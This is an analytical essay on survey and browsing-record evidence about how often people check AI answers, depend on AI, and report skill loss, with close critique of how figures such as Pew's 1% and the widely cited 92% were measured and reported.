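The published percentages don't show how many people reported both relying on AI without evaluating its output and making mistakes because of AI. If 66% had done the first and 56% the second, the overlap could be anywhere from 22% to 56% of users. At the lower end, 34% of users would have made mistakes due to AI despite always evaluating its output. This is possible because a person can check a text and miss the error, or misunderstand a correct answer. Gillespie and colleagues mention misinterpretation as a possible cause.

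People who reported both relying on AI without evaluating it and making mistakes due to AI may have been thinking of different occasions. For example, a paralegal might use ten accurate AI meeting summaries without checking them, then carefully check AI's work on a contract but miss a wrong date. She could report both, even though the unchecked summaries did no harm.

People who use AI more have more opportunities both to skip a check and to make a mistake, so heavy use alone could produce a link between the two answers. Checking could weaken that link, because employees who review their old work may find and report mistakes that careless colleagues never notice. Unchecked output still plausibly causes many mistakes, but to show this, researchers would have to follow individual pieces of output from the chatbot to the finished work. Gillespie and colleagues warn that their data, all self-reported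 at a single time, can't establish causes.

### Feeling unable to work without AI

Two items come closer to measuring dependence. Among employees, 43% had at least sometimes felt they could not complete their work without AI, and 49% had at least sometimes relied on it for a task "rather than learning how to do it yourself". Among students, the shares were 53% and 57%, or 77% and 81% if those who answered "rarely" are included.

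People can feel unable to complete a piece of work without AI for different reasons. A translator may have the skill but not the time, because her employer now expects three times as many pages a day. A shop owner who needs one letter in Korean may never have had the skill. A programmer may no longer be able to write code that he once wrote easily. All three could choose "sometimes", though only the programmer has lost an ability. The item also doesn't cover whether people have tried to manage without AI or find it hard to stop using it, which would be closer to dependence as a loss of control.

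Using AI instead of learning a task can be sensible when the task would take a day to learn and is needed only once, such as reformatting a spreadsheet. For a student, it may defeat the purpose of the exercise. Gillespie and colleagues cautiously interpret the employees' answers as a risk that skills will decline. Finding out whether skills have already declined would require testing them.

### Australia, New Zealand and China

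What employees admitted differed widely between the study's country summaries. The figures below come from University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for Australia and from the matching summaries for New Zealand and China. In the summaries, the item on unchecked use refers to "evaluating its accuracy".

| What employees reported | Australia | New Zealand | China |
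|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 57% | 51% | 78% |
| Made mistakes in their work due to AI | 59% | 46% | 73% |
| Presented AI-generated content as their own | 51% | 43% | 87% |

Chance may explain some of the differences. If about two thirds of the Australian respondents had jobs, as in the whole study, and 59% of those used AI at work, about 400 people answered these questions. If the number in New Zealand was similar, chance could produce the six-percentage-point gap in unchecked reliance. The 13-point gap in mistakes is harder to explain that way, and the gaps with China are larger still. In Australia, slightly more people reported mistakes than unchecked reliance, so at least a few must have reported mistakes without ever having relied on output they hadn't evaluated.

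Chinese employees may really evaluate AI output less often, but they may also have had more opportunities to skip a check. In the 2024 survey, 93% of employees in China used AI at work, compared with 59% in Australia. This difference doesn't directly raise the Chinese percentages, which cover only AI users. But in emerging economies, a group in which Gillespie and colleagues include China, about half of users used AI at work at least weekly, compared with 37% of users in advanced economies.

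When a survey asks whether employees have ever skipped a check, the results depend heavily on how much they use AI. Suppose every employee has a 1% chance of skipping the check on each AI answer. About 18% of those who have received 20 answers will have skipped at least one check (1 − 0.99²⁰), compared with 92% of those who have received 250 (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). A survey that counts everyone except those answering "never" would make the second group look five times as careless, even though both groups are equally careful.

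The study offers some evidence of this. Frequency of use was a strong predictor of careless or inappropriate use. Once Gillespie and colleagues controlled for frequency, differences between industries disappeared, but differences by age, income and training remained. Comparing Australian and Chinese employees who use AI equally often would show how much of the national gap remains.

People in different countries may also use answer scales differently. Those who avoid the ends of a scale will tend to avoid "never", and in this study any other answer counts as an admission. A general habit of agreeing or choosing high answers is less likely to explain the Chinese results, because it should also raise reports of worry. Only 43% of people in China felt at least moderately worried about AI, compared with 61% across all countries.

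Employees in China may be more willing to admit unchecked use because they see less wrong with it. In the Chinese summary, 92% of people accept or approve of AI, compared with 49% in the Australian one. The two countries differ most on presenting AI content as one's own, which 87% admitted in China and 51% in Australia. Where most people approve of AI, employees may see this as ordinary office work.

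### What people conceal, and what they assume about others

Many of these questions are admission items, where one answer reflects badly on the respondent. Responses can therefore be skewed by social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of. This bias can affect even anonymous surveys, because people also want to think well of themselves. Gillespie and colleagues kept their survey anonymous to encourage honesty, but cautioned that employees might still have underreported careless use.

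Psychologists try to get round this bias by asking indirect questions, such as questions about people's peers. For *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but respondents put the figure for their peers at about 90%. As the University of Chicago explains in *Are students hiding their AI use*, respondents and their peers come from the same population, so honest and well-informed answers to both questions should give about the same average.

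The researchers then showed the gap to a second group, of 98 undergraduates, and asked what might explain it. The students mentioned shame, fear of seeming lazy or incapable, and fear of punishment. Ling and colleagues concluded that social desirability bias was a key reason for underreporting. This evidence is indirect, because the students were explaining other people's answers and the researchers had no record of actual use to check which figure was closer to the truth.

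The reports about peers may be too high. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, points out that students hear others talk about ChatGPT and see it open on laptops, but don't notice classmates who write without it. Students also commonly overestimate how much their peers drink, use drugs or have casual sex.

The wording could also inflate the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of the students believed that "the average student on campus uses AI". If 60% of students use it, the typical student does, and everyone could correctly agree with that statement. The 90% would then be the share of students who think AI use is typical, so subtracting 60% from it would not give the amount of underreporting.

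Asking for a percentage avoids this problem. For *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), researchers at another selective American college asked students what share of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork. The average estimate was 65.2%, while 61.6% of students reported using it at least occasionally. The researchers treated the self-reports as the actual rate and concluded that students slightly overestimated their peers' use. Ling and colleagues interpreted the same kind of gap as underreporting. Without a record of what students did, the gap alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

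Reports about peers can also be too low if people hide their AI use. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), an interview study of 19 computing students, most concealed their use from classmates and instructors, for example by closing tabs or dimming the screen. Eight were comfortable disclosing it to certain people, such as close friends or those already using AI openly. A student's estimate of peers' use may therefore depend heavily on who their friends are.

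In a similar comparison from the Melbourne–KPMG study, 47% of employees said they had used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, while 63% had seen or heard of other people doing so. Among students, the figures were 56% and 84%. These gaps don't measure concealment, because many people can know about one person's misuse. If one person in an office of ten pastes client data into a chatbot and the other nine hear about it, 10% have done it and 90% know of someone else who has.

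A list experiment avoids asking about peers. Researchers give a random half of the respondents a list of harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half receive the same list with one sensitive statement added. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of people must have counted the sensitive statement, though no individual has admitted to it. Nguyen and Goto (2024) used this method in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* and found that Vietnamese undergraduates concealed cheating with AI when asked directly. According to the article *Research* in the newsletter The Cheat Sheet, they surveyed nearly 1,400 students in May 2023, and cheating was nearly three times the admitted level. List experiments have their own errors, since the unusual format can confuse people or make them suspicious.

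In a pilot survey for *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), about a third of the students who had generated code with AI admitted plagiarism. The researchers concluded that students were not shy about admitting it in anonymous surveys, but the result doesn't show that the other two thirds answered honestly. When the researchers offered 15 students an interview on the subject, only one accepted.

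None of these studies measured how many employees conceal unchecked use, so their figures can't be used to correct the 66%. Concealment would make the true share higher. But some employees may exaggerate their use of AI to seem up to date, since 48% worried about being left behind if they didn't use it at work.

Differences in candour alone could explain the gap between Australia and China. Suppose that 80% of users in both countries have at some time relied on AI output without evaluating it. If about three in ten of those users in Australia don't admit it, and only one in forty in China, the reported rates would be 57% and 78%, the same as in the survey. A list experiment in both countries could test this, but it would need far larger samples. With 400 Australian users split between two lists, and answers typically varying by about one statement, the margin of error would be around 20 percentage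 points, nearly as large as the gap.

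## How often people say they check AI answers, and what browsing records show

The Melbourne–KPMG study counted employees who had ever relied on AI output without evaluating it. Other surveys ask how often people check, usually with answers from "always" to "never". The results vary so widely that headlines have put the share of people who verify AI answers at both 95% and 8%.

### The King's College London question

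In April 2026 the polling company Opinium surveyed British students and workers for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the first round of a new tracking survey. The survey asked how often people "check or verify the output before using it" when using AI for work or study tasks, and gave "checking original sources or references" as an example. The question covered only people who said they used AI, who were 899 of the 1,000 students and 837 of the 1,215 workers.

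| | Always | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Students who use AI** | 15% | 28% | 37% | 15% | 4% |
| **Workers who use AI** | 20% | 24% | 31% | 15% | 10% |

King's College London stressed that only 43% of students and 44% of workers usually or always check what AI gives them. Workers were more likely than students to choose both "always" and "never", and both differences are larger than chance would normally produce. The headline of Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026) turned the students' 43% into "half", though the article itself says "less than half". If the headline had counted every answer except "never", it could have said that 95% of students check.

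Opinium also asked whether AI had "ever produced work or content you used" with any of six problems. Among users, 85% of students and 65% of workers reported at least one. Times Higher Education wrote that "despite this" 19% of students rarely or never verify the output. Students reported factual errors (37%) and made-up sources, quotes or statistics (31%), but also missing nuance (30%), the wrong tone (29%), bland text (26%) and unhelpful advice (25%). A student whose only complaint was bland text had little reason to start checking references. Nine percent of students said the faults had caused a serious problem, and 36% said a moderate one.

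The overlap between the two groups could also be small. If 85% of student users have met a problem and 19% rarely or never check, then between 4% and 19% have done both. People who check find more problems. Students reported made-up sources more often than workers did (31% against 18%), perhaps because they ask AI for references more often or look at them more closely.

### Why other surveys give different figures

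In 2026, several companies published surveys with similar questions. The cybersecurity company F-Secure surveyed 1,500 consumers in the United States and Britain (*AI chatbots*, 2026). Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026), a marketing firm's press release, reports a survey of 2,127 American adults. Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing résumés, surveyed just over 1,000 employed Americans, according to Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026). The 95% headline comes from *Instant Intelligence*, research that the advertising technology company The Trade Desk ran with the consultancy PA Consulting.

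| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | Chatbot users in the US and UK | 29.9% regularly check, 34.6% only sometimes, 35.5% rarely or never |
| Clear Spark Digital | US adults who use AI | 17.4% always verify, about 12% rarely or never |
| Resume Now, in Trade and Industry Development | Employed US adults | 35% rarely or only occasionally review output before using it |
| The Trade Desk | US and UK consumers | 95% double-check AI search results using other sources |

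All four sponsors have something to sell. F-Secure sells protection against online risks. The Trade Desk helps companies advertise on websites, so it benefits if people leave the chatbot to visit those sites. These interests may affect which answers the sponsors highlight, but they don't make the figures wrong.

Frequency words are one reason the figures differ. Someone who checks six answers in ten could reasonably choose "usually" or "sometimes". In *Wired to be connected?*, a small study of phone use, people applied such terms loosely. Five participants said they "rarely ever" used Facebook, but their phones recorded an average of nearly six minutes a day, and one of them averaged 15. A numeric category was also imprecise, as the 16 people who chose "10–20 min" averaged anywhere from 5 to 66 minutes. Still, the groups who reported more use did, on average, use Facebook more. If the same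 holds for checking, frequency questions can show which groups check more, but not how much anyone checks.

Sponsors then group the answers differently. Clear Spark Digital's headline says that 17% "consistently" check, but this counts only those who answered "always" and leaves out the roughly 70% of users who fall between "always" and "rarely". F-Secure highlights the 70.1% who check sometimes at most. The equivalent figure for the King's students is 56%, so when grouped the same way, the two surveys differ by much less than their headlines suggest. The Trade Desk doesn't say how often its 95% double-check. If that figure includes everyone who ever does, it matches the share of King's students who ever check.

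People also differ in what they call checking. The example in the King's question suggests checking sources and references, so a student who compares a summary with her lecture notes might not count that as checking. In Clear Spark Digital's survey, 72% of AI users turned to Google to check an answer and 46% looked at the sources the AI had cited, but 41% asked the same AI tool a follow-up question. In F-Secure's survey, about a fifth of those who check answers ask the same chatbot again, and 53.5% rely on their own knowledge. Asking again may expose an inconsistency, but if the chatbot repeats its mistake, the user may take the repetition as confirmation. A survey that counts all these methods will find more checking than one that counts only independent sources.

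Respondents' answers also depend on the tasks they have in mind. King's College London asked only about work and study, where a mistake may lower a grade or embarrass someone in front of a client. F-Secure asked about chatbot answers generally, which for many people include recipes and film suggestions. Of those who used chatbots for many kinds of task, 41.4% said they rarely or never checked the answers, compared with 25.8% of those who used them only for certain tasks or simple ones. F-Secure suggests that people who use chatbots widely may come to trust them in general instead of judging them task by task, or that people who check little are more willing to use AI for everything. People who use chatbots widely may also get more answers that aren't worth checking.

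Even for health, where mistakes can be dangerous, people who don't check AI answers don't necessarily accept them. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people about online health information, and 63 of them had used chatbots for it. Of those 63, 12 had cross-checked the information and 30 had followed the advice, so at least 21, a third of the group, had done neither. These people had little reason to check the advice because they weren't going to follow it.

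The results also depend on who is surveyed. Clear Spark Digital recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and only 2.4% of its sample had never used an AI tool to find information. Almost half used one daily. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues a year earlier, only 63% of American adults used generative AI even rarely. People who use AI often have more chances to skip a check, and Clear Spark Digital found that 14% of daily users said they always verified, compared with 17.4% of all users.

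The press release's main contrast is between the 78.5% who have made a real-life decision based on AI and the 17.4% who always verify, which also makes unchecked decisions look more common than the survey can show. Only about 9% of respondents had made such decisions while rarely or never verifying what AI told them.

### Feeling responsible for checking

F-Secure contrasts its figures on checking with the 89.5% of users who consider it fully or mostly their own responsibility to verify chatbots' answers. It attributes the gap to automation bias, the tendency to become less vigilant about a machine's output. This is possible, but the two results conflict only if taking responsibility means checking every answer. People may accept that a mistake would be their own fault and still not check a film's running time.

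F-Secure also describes the 35.5% in two ways. The chart is about how often users check chatbots' answers, but the list of key findings limits the figure to answers that "sound confident". These would be different questions, because people might well check confident answers less often than hesitant ones.

The format of a question can also affect the results considerably. Given a list of risky behaviours, 30.9% of users ticked that they had relied on an answer without checking it. That is fewer than the 35.5% who said they rarely or never check, and less than half of the 70.1% who said they check no more than sometimes. Some of those who didn't tick it may never have relied on the answers they left unchecked. Others may have skimmed the list, or not thought of a trivial answer as something they had "relied" on. In the Melbourne–KPMG study, employees rated how often they had done much the same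 thing at work, and 66% said they had done it.

### Where the 92% figure came from

The claim that 92% of people don't check AI answers goes back to a survey about links in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above many of its search results. *The AI Trust Gap* (Martin, 2025) reported the survey for Exploding Topics, a trends website owned by the marketing software company Semrush. The survey asked American web users how often they followed the links. Of those who responded, 7.71% said they always did and 10.97% said they usually did, while more than 40% said they rarely or never did. The article's headline, "Only 8% Always Check Sources", rounded the first figure and described following links as checking.

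Subtracting 8% from 100% gives the 92%. *Fallacies* (2025), a student's blog post, quotes the news headline "92 Percent of People Don't Check Their AI Answers", which the website AI Apps for Authors attributes to the business magazine *Inc.* The post also repeats the article's percentages for misleading content, missing context and harmful advice, and all three match Martin's survey. By March 2026, AI Reliance Test's *92% of People Don't Verify AI Answers* (2026), a page promoting an online quiz, was making the stronger claim that 92% of AI users "never fact-check the answers they receive".

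The 92% had thus gone from describing people who don't always follow the links in Google's summaries to describing people who never check AI answers of any kind, as if following a link were the only way to check a fact. The figure includes people who usually follow the links, people who look elsewhere, and people who ignore the summaries altogether. In Martin's survey, 21% never trusted AI Overviews, and someone who scrolls past a summary has nothing to verify. Among those who never followed the links, only 1.96% always trusted the summaries. *Fallacies*, written by a student, makes a similar objection, that people who don't verify a source don't necessarily believe what the AI wrote.

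The main questions also went only to people who had noticed an increase in AI-generated content, which excluded 88 of the 1,115 who began the survey.

### What people report about opening source links

In a larger survey, more people said they clicked through to sources. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. Among those who had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week, 33% said they always or often clicked through to the sources, 37% said they sometimes did, and 28% said they rarely or never did. In Martin's survey, only 18.7% said they always or usually clicked. The wording may explain part of the difference, because "often" is less demanding than "usually". The Reuters Institute's figures also cover several countries and include only people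 who remembered seeing an AI answer recently.

In both surveys, people who trusted the summaries were more likely to report opening the links. The Reuters Institute found that 46% of those who trusted AI answers said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. It suggests that many people open links to read more on a subject rather than to check the answer, or that they come to trust AI answers after seeing that the sources agree. Both explanations are plausible, and both are reasons not to treat clicks as a sign of distrust.

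Martin's figures could also reflect careless answering. Of those who always followed the links, 62.82% also always trusted the summaries, or about 49 of 78 people. In a group this small, a few dozen respondents who chose "always" for every question without reading it could produce most of the pattern.

A widely reported figure for chatbots is much lower. In an episode of the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), the researcher Amy Ross Arguedas said that around 4% of respondents in 27 countries and territories always or often clicked through from AI chatbots to news sources, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. The 4% is low mainly because few people use chatbots for news. Among those who do, 42% said they always or often clicked through, according to Press Gazette, a British magazine about journalism. The two figures are consistent, since about 10% of respondents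 worldwide had used a chatbot for news in the past week, and 42% of 10% is about 4%. But the marketing news site PPC Land presented the 4% as a share of chatbot users, which made them look about ten times less likely to open a source than they said they were.

Ross Arguedas warned that people may not remember what they did, or may give the answer they think is socially desirable. Browsing records avoid both problems.

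### What people did after seeing Google's summaries

The best-known records come from the Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, which analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. The participants were panel members who had agreed to install an app that tracked the pages they visited. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 12,593 of these (18%) produced an AI summary. Some 58% of participants made at least one such search.

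Pew analyzed individual visits to search pages. It sorted them by what each person did next, using the address of the next page they opened and the time they opened it.

| What happened after the visit | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| The person clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| The person clicked a source link in the summary | 1% | – |
| The person ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

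In the remaining visits, people searched Google again or went to a page that wasn't linked from the results. Even without an AI summary, people clicked a result in only about one visit in seven. Many searches, such as one for the time in Tokyo, need no further reading.

The lower click rate on pages with summaries doesn't prove that the summaries put people off clicking. Google showed summaries for 60% of searches beginning with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches with one or two words. Someone who types a single word may be looking for a particular website, which they would click on with or without a summary. To isolate the effect of the summaries, researchers would have to show them to a random half of people making the same searches.

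The records also have gaps. Pew did not have copies of the pages people had seen, so it reran the searches between 7 and 17 April and recorded the results. A search that produced no summary in March may have produced one in April, or the summary may have cited different sources. Pew collected at most three source links per summary, so it would have missed clicks on any others unless the link also appeared among the ordinary results. But when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary, which would raise the 1%.

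Google dismissed the study, saying it used a "flawed methodology" and searches that did not represent Google's traffic, PPC Land reported. Google has a stake in the matter because publishers blame the summaries for their loss of readers. People who let a company record their browsing may differ from other users, but the differences would have to be very large to turn 1% into anything close to the 33% in the Reuters Institute's survey.

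### Why the two kinds of figure can't be subtracted

The survey figure of 33% is the share of people who say they click, and the browsing figure of 1% is the share of visits that include a click, so the 32-point difference between them does not measure how much people exaggerate. People who search a lot count once in a survey but many times in browsing records.

Suppose that 33 out of 100 people say they often click on the sources. Each of the 33 sees three AI summaries in a month and opens a source for two of them, making 66 clicks in total. The other 67 people see 30 summaries each and never click. Only 3% of the 2,109 summaries led to a click, although everyone answered the survey accurately. If all 100 people had seen three summaries each, the figure would have been 22%.

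The share of visits with a click also doesn't determine the share of people who clicked. If each search in Pew's data is one visit, 1% of the searches with a summary is about 126 clicks. A dozen people could have made nearly all of them, or 126 people could have clicked once each, which would be almost a quarter of the roughly 520 people who had a search with a summary.

The arithmetic can explain only part of the gap, though. If people who "often" click do so at least half the time, and only 1% of all visits lead to a click on a source, then these people can account for no more than 2% of visits. A third of users are very unlikely to make so few searches. Including clicks on ordinary results brings the total to 9% of visits, so these people could account for up to 18%, which is much more plausible. Some survey respondents may have been thinking of any link on the page. Others probably used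 "often" loosely or remembered more clicks than they had made.

The Reuters Institute described its survey as "broadly in line" with Pew's analysis. Both show that most people don't routinely open the sources, but these figures can't show whether the rates agree. The survey was conducted several months later in six countries and covered only people who recalled seeing an AI answer, while Pew's records also include visits by people who never noticed the summary. Comparing the rates properly would require survey answers and browsing records from the same people over the same weeks, with a click rate calculated for each person.

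### When a missing click hides a check

People can check an AI summary without clicking its links. They might compare it with the extracts from other websites on the same page, or with what they already know. In Pew's data, a second Google search to confirm a claim would count as continuing to search, and typing in a hospital's web address would count as leaving Google for another site. If someone used an untracked phone to check or asked a colleague, the records would show only that they had stopped browsing. Searching again is probably common, since 76.8% of F-Secure's respondents who check said they did so by searching online.

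Clicking on a source doesn't prove that someone checked the AI's answer, because they may have wanted to buy something, see a photograph or read the whole story. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 44% of chatbot users who clicked through said they did so to verify facts and 43% to check the source. People who clicked through from search engines or social media cited these reasons less often, but more than half of the chatbot users didn't give verifying facts as a reason. A reader may also open a source, read only a few lines and miss a sentence that contradicts the AI's summary.

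Pew's 1% figure is therefore a good measure of how rarely people open the cited sources straight after a search, but not of how rarely they check the AI summaries. It is even less useful for measuring overreliance, because Pew did not assess whether the summaries were right or whether people believed them.

### How well people remember what they did

Researchers who study phones and social media have compared self-reports with device records for years. In 2021 Douglas Parry and colleagues combined such comparisons in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. According to *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students*, the meta-analysis found that fewer than 10% of self-reports of screen time were within 5% of the logged time. This is a strict test, since someone who used a phone for three hours would have to be right to within nine minutes. *Problematic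 Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* reports that about as many studies found underreporting as overreporting, so there is no standard correction for these errors.

Some errors in self-reports are very large. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* describes an early study by Reynol Junco in which 49 students reported spending 145 minutes a day on Facebook, while software on their computers logged 26 minutes. The software didn't track phone use, which may explain part of the difference.

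People report their use more accurately when they only have to choose a range. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' survey answers with data they donated from the app. For about 60% of users, the logged time fell within the range they had chosen, with a 25% tolerance. Almost all the others had reported too much. By the same method, 74% correctly reported how often they used the app. Even so, the correlation between reports and records was only low to moderate, so the survey answers were not very good at showing who used TikTok more than others.

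The period people are asked about can also affect how accurate their answers are. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared the phone records of 495 adolescents with two of their own estimates. The phones logged an average of 1.64 hours of social media a day. The adolescents reported 1.44 hours when asked about the past year, and 1.63 when asked again after the tracking period. An average this accurate can still hide large individual errors, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

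People probably find it harder to remember how often they check AI answers than how much time they spend on screens. They have to recall both how many answers they used and how many they checked, and a quick look at a source is less memorable than an hour on TikTok. They may also overstate how often they check, because checking sounds responsible. A same-day question about the last answer someone used would rely much less on memory than one about what they usually do.

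Researchers are only beginning to collect the chatbot records that such comparisons need. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), students reported how many prompts they had written for an assignment by choosing ranges such as 3–5 or 6–10. The researchers thought errors were most likely among heavy users, who had to choose between neighbouring ranges well after finishing the work, and recommended checking the answers against server logs. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) collected both ChatGPT histories donated by users and the users' own reports of how often they used it. Reported frequency was similar among people who went on to share further records and those who didn't. Researchers could also compare each person's report with their history to test its accuracy, though only for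 ChatGPT, because the histories didn't cover other chatbots.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of people who use AI to fill in surveys, compared what participants said about their AI use with recorded signs of copying and pasting. At the end of a questionnaire, the researchers asked participants whether they had used AI to complete it, and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 38.8% admitted using AI, and the copy-and-paste records had already flagged 89.5% of them. The other admissions may have come from people who clicked at random. On Prolific, nobody admitted using AI. Participants are unlikely to have forgotten, as they had only just finished the questionnaire, but a denial is harder to confirm than an admission, because someone can retype a chatbot's answer from another screen without pasting anything.

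Chatbot logs would similarly miss checking done outside the chat. They could show that a user asked for a source or questioned a figure, but not that the user then checked a book.

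## Reported loss of skills compared with tests

Surveys also ask whether AI is making people worse at thinking, writing or solving problems on their own. To answer accurately, respondents would have to compare their current ability without AI to their ability before they started using it, and few people have a record of either. Some surveys avoid the comparison by asking what AI does to people in general. Others ask respondents how they have changed, or how much effort a recent task took.

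### Expected harm to people in general

The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University asked 1,005 American adults in July 2025 how AI was likely to affect twelve human capacities by 2035. Four of these capacities concern thinking and learning most directly.

| Capacity | Mainly negative change | Equally negative and positive | Mainly positive change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Capacity and willingness to think deeply about complex concepts" | 53% | 16% | 14% |
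| Thinking analytically about thinking | 53% | 19% | 10% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 48% | 22% | 16% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 38% | 23% | 24% |

Elon University's *Poll*, a news release about the survey, says in its headline that Americans expect AI "to harm many essential human abilities". For all twelve capacities, more people expected mainly negative change than mainly positive. But a majority expected mainly negative change for only three: the two at the top of the table, and social and emotional intelligence (55%).

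These are forecasts, so a respondent who has seen no decline can still expect one by 2035. The item on deep thinking also combines "capacity and willingness", so a respondent who thinks people will still be able to think deeply but will be less willing to would have to call that a negative change.

In its April 2026 survey of the British public, King's College London asked separately about people's current skills and the work they produce with AI. A random half of the sample said whether AI was making people better or worse at various tasks "without the help of AI", and the other half judged the quality of what people produce with its help. For mental arithmetic without AI, 38% said people were getting worse and 21% said better. For numerical calculations with AI, 23% said worse and 32% said better. The two tasks are not identical, but respondents seem to have understood that people can produce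 better results with a tool while becoming less able to manage without it. If a question leaves out "without the help of AI", respondents could answer about either skill or assisted work.

### Perceived change in oneself

King's College London also split the sample to compare what people say about others with what they say about themselves. It asked one half about "people's ability to think for themselves" and the other half about their own ability.

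| AI tools are making this ability... | People in general | The respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 11% | 15% |
| No different | 16% | 30% |
| Worse | 60% | 27% |
| Don't know | 13% | 10% |
| "I don't use AI tools" | not offered | 18% |

In *More fear than hope*, a set of slides about the survey, Simperl (2026) summed up the contrast as "AI is affecting other people, just not us". Communication researchers call this kind of belief the third-person effect, and respondents may well be showing it here. But 42% of them reported an effect on themselves, good or bad. Excluding the 18% who don't use AI raises that share to about half, and the share reporting a worse ability from 27% to 33%.

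The rest of the gap could exist even if everyone judged correctly. Suppose AI has weakened the thinking of 30 out of 100 people and not affected the other 70. All 100 could truthfully say that AI is making people's thinking worse, but only 30 could truthfully say that it is making their own thinking worse.

Among students, 41% of men and 26% of women said AI was improving their ability to think for themselves, while 28% of men and 46% of women said it was making that ability worse. Times Higher Education reported the 41% of men and the 46% of women side by side, although they gave opposite answers. Only 5% to 6% of students didn't use AI, so non-users can't explain the difference between men and women.

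Men and women may use AI differently, and AI may affect their thinking differently. They may also start from different opinions of AI. Among students, 52% of men and 39% of women thought AI was positive for humanity, and people who like a technology may be more inclined to believe it is doing them good. King's College London didn't test anyone's thinking, so the survey can't separate these explanations. Students may also interpret "think for yourself" differently, some as solving a problem without help and others as forming their own opinions.

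Feelings about AI use are different from both reported and tested loss of skills. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) is based on a January 2025 survey of 500 American adults who used large language models. A random half of them said whether they had ever felt they were "being lazy or taking a too-easy shortcut". The other half said whether they had ever felt they were "becoming too dependent on the LLM to give you answers" instead of thinking things through.

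| Ever felt this when using AI | A lot of times | Sometimes | Not very often | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy, or taking a too-easy shortcut | 9% | 17% | 24% | 43% |
| Too dependent on AI for answers | 4% | 12% | 17% | 63% |

The summary of *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports that 50% of respondents had felt lazy and 33% had felt too dependent. Both figures include people who had felt this way "not very often", and without them the shares are 26% and 16%. The half-samples were small, with margins of error of 7 to 7.5 percentage points.

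Few of these people thought AI had worsened their problem-solving skills. When the centre asked all 500 respondents how using AI had affected those skills, 45% reported an improvement, 42% saw little effect and only 7% reported a decline. Even if everyone in the 7% had felt too dependent, about four fifths of the people who felt that way would not have reported worse problem-solving. Someone can feel lazy for asking a chatbot to plan dinner and still believe they know how to cook. The Melbourne–KPMG item on using AI instead of learning a task is similarly limited, because it records that choice but doesn't measure the resulting skill.

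The 45% who reported an improvement are equally hard to interpret, because the question didn't specify whether to judge problem-solving with or without AI. A man who now fixes his own spreadsheets by pasting error messages into ChatGPT solves more problems than he used to and could reasonably report an improvement, but he might still be unable to fix them without the chatbot.

### Lee and colleagues on effort in recent tasks

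People may find it easier to describe a recent task than a gradual change in themselves. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft asked 319 knowledge workers, such as programmers, administrators and teachers, about recent tasks. They recruited participants through Prolific and accepted only people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. About 72% of participants were under 35, and 97% used ChatGPT.

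Each participant described three real examples of using AI at work. Where possible, the examples covered creating something, finding information and getting advice. In the questionnaire, the researchers suggested looking at the chat history, so participants didn't have to rely on memory alone. After removing vague and duplicate examples, the researchers had 936 tasks. In one, a nurse used ChatGPT to write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients, then compared it with her hospital's guidelines.

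Asked whether they had "ever done any reflective/critical thinking" when doing the task with AI, participants answered yes for 555 of the tasks (59%). The researchers had given examples such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of code. In their explanations, participants also counted setting a goal, rewriting a prompt and making a text sound less like AI, so a yes doesn't always mean that the person checked whether the output was true. A single occasion was also enough for a yes, as with the Melbourne–KPMG question on unchecked use.

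Lee and colleagues asked participants about the effort they put into six activities, taken from educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom's classification of learning goals. Participants compared the effort each activity took with doing the task without AI, on a five-point scale from "much less effort" to "much more effort". They could also mark an activity as irrelevant, and the percentages exclude those answers.

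| Activity | Less effort with AI | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts and ideas | 72% | 4% |
| Organising and translating ideas | 79% | 5% |
| Solving problems | 69% | 5% |
| Breaking down a problem | 72% | 4% |
| Putting together ideas | 76% | 5% |
| Evaluating and quality checking | 55% | 16% |

AI saved effort less often in evaluation than in any other activity, and in about one task in six it made evaluation take more effort. A lawyer said he had to spend time verifying ChatGPT's output because it tended to invent material that supported his argument.

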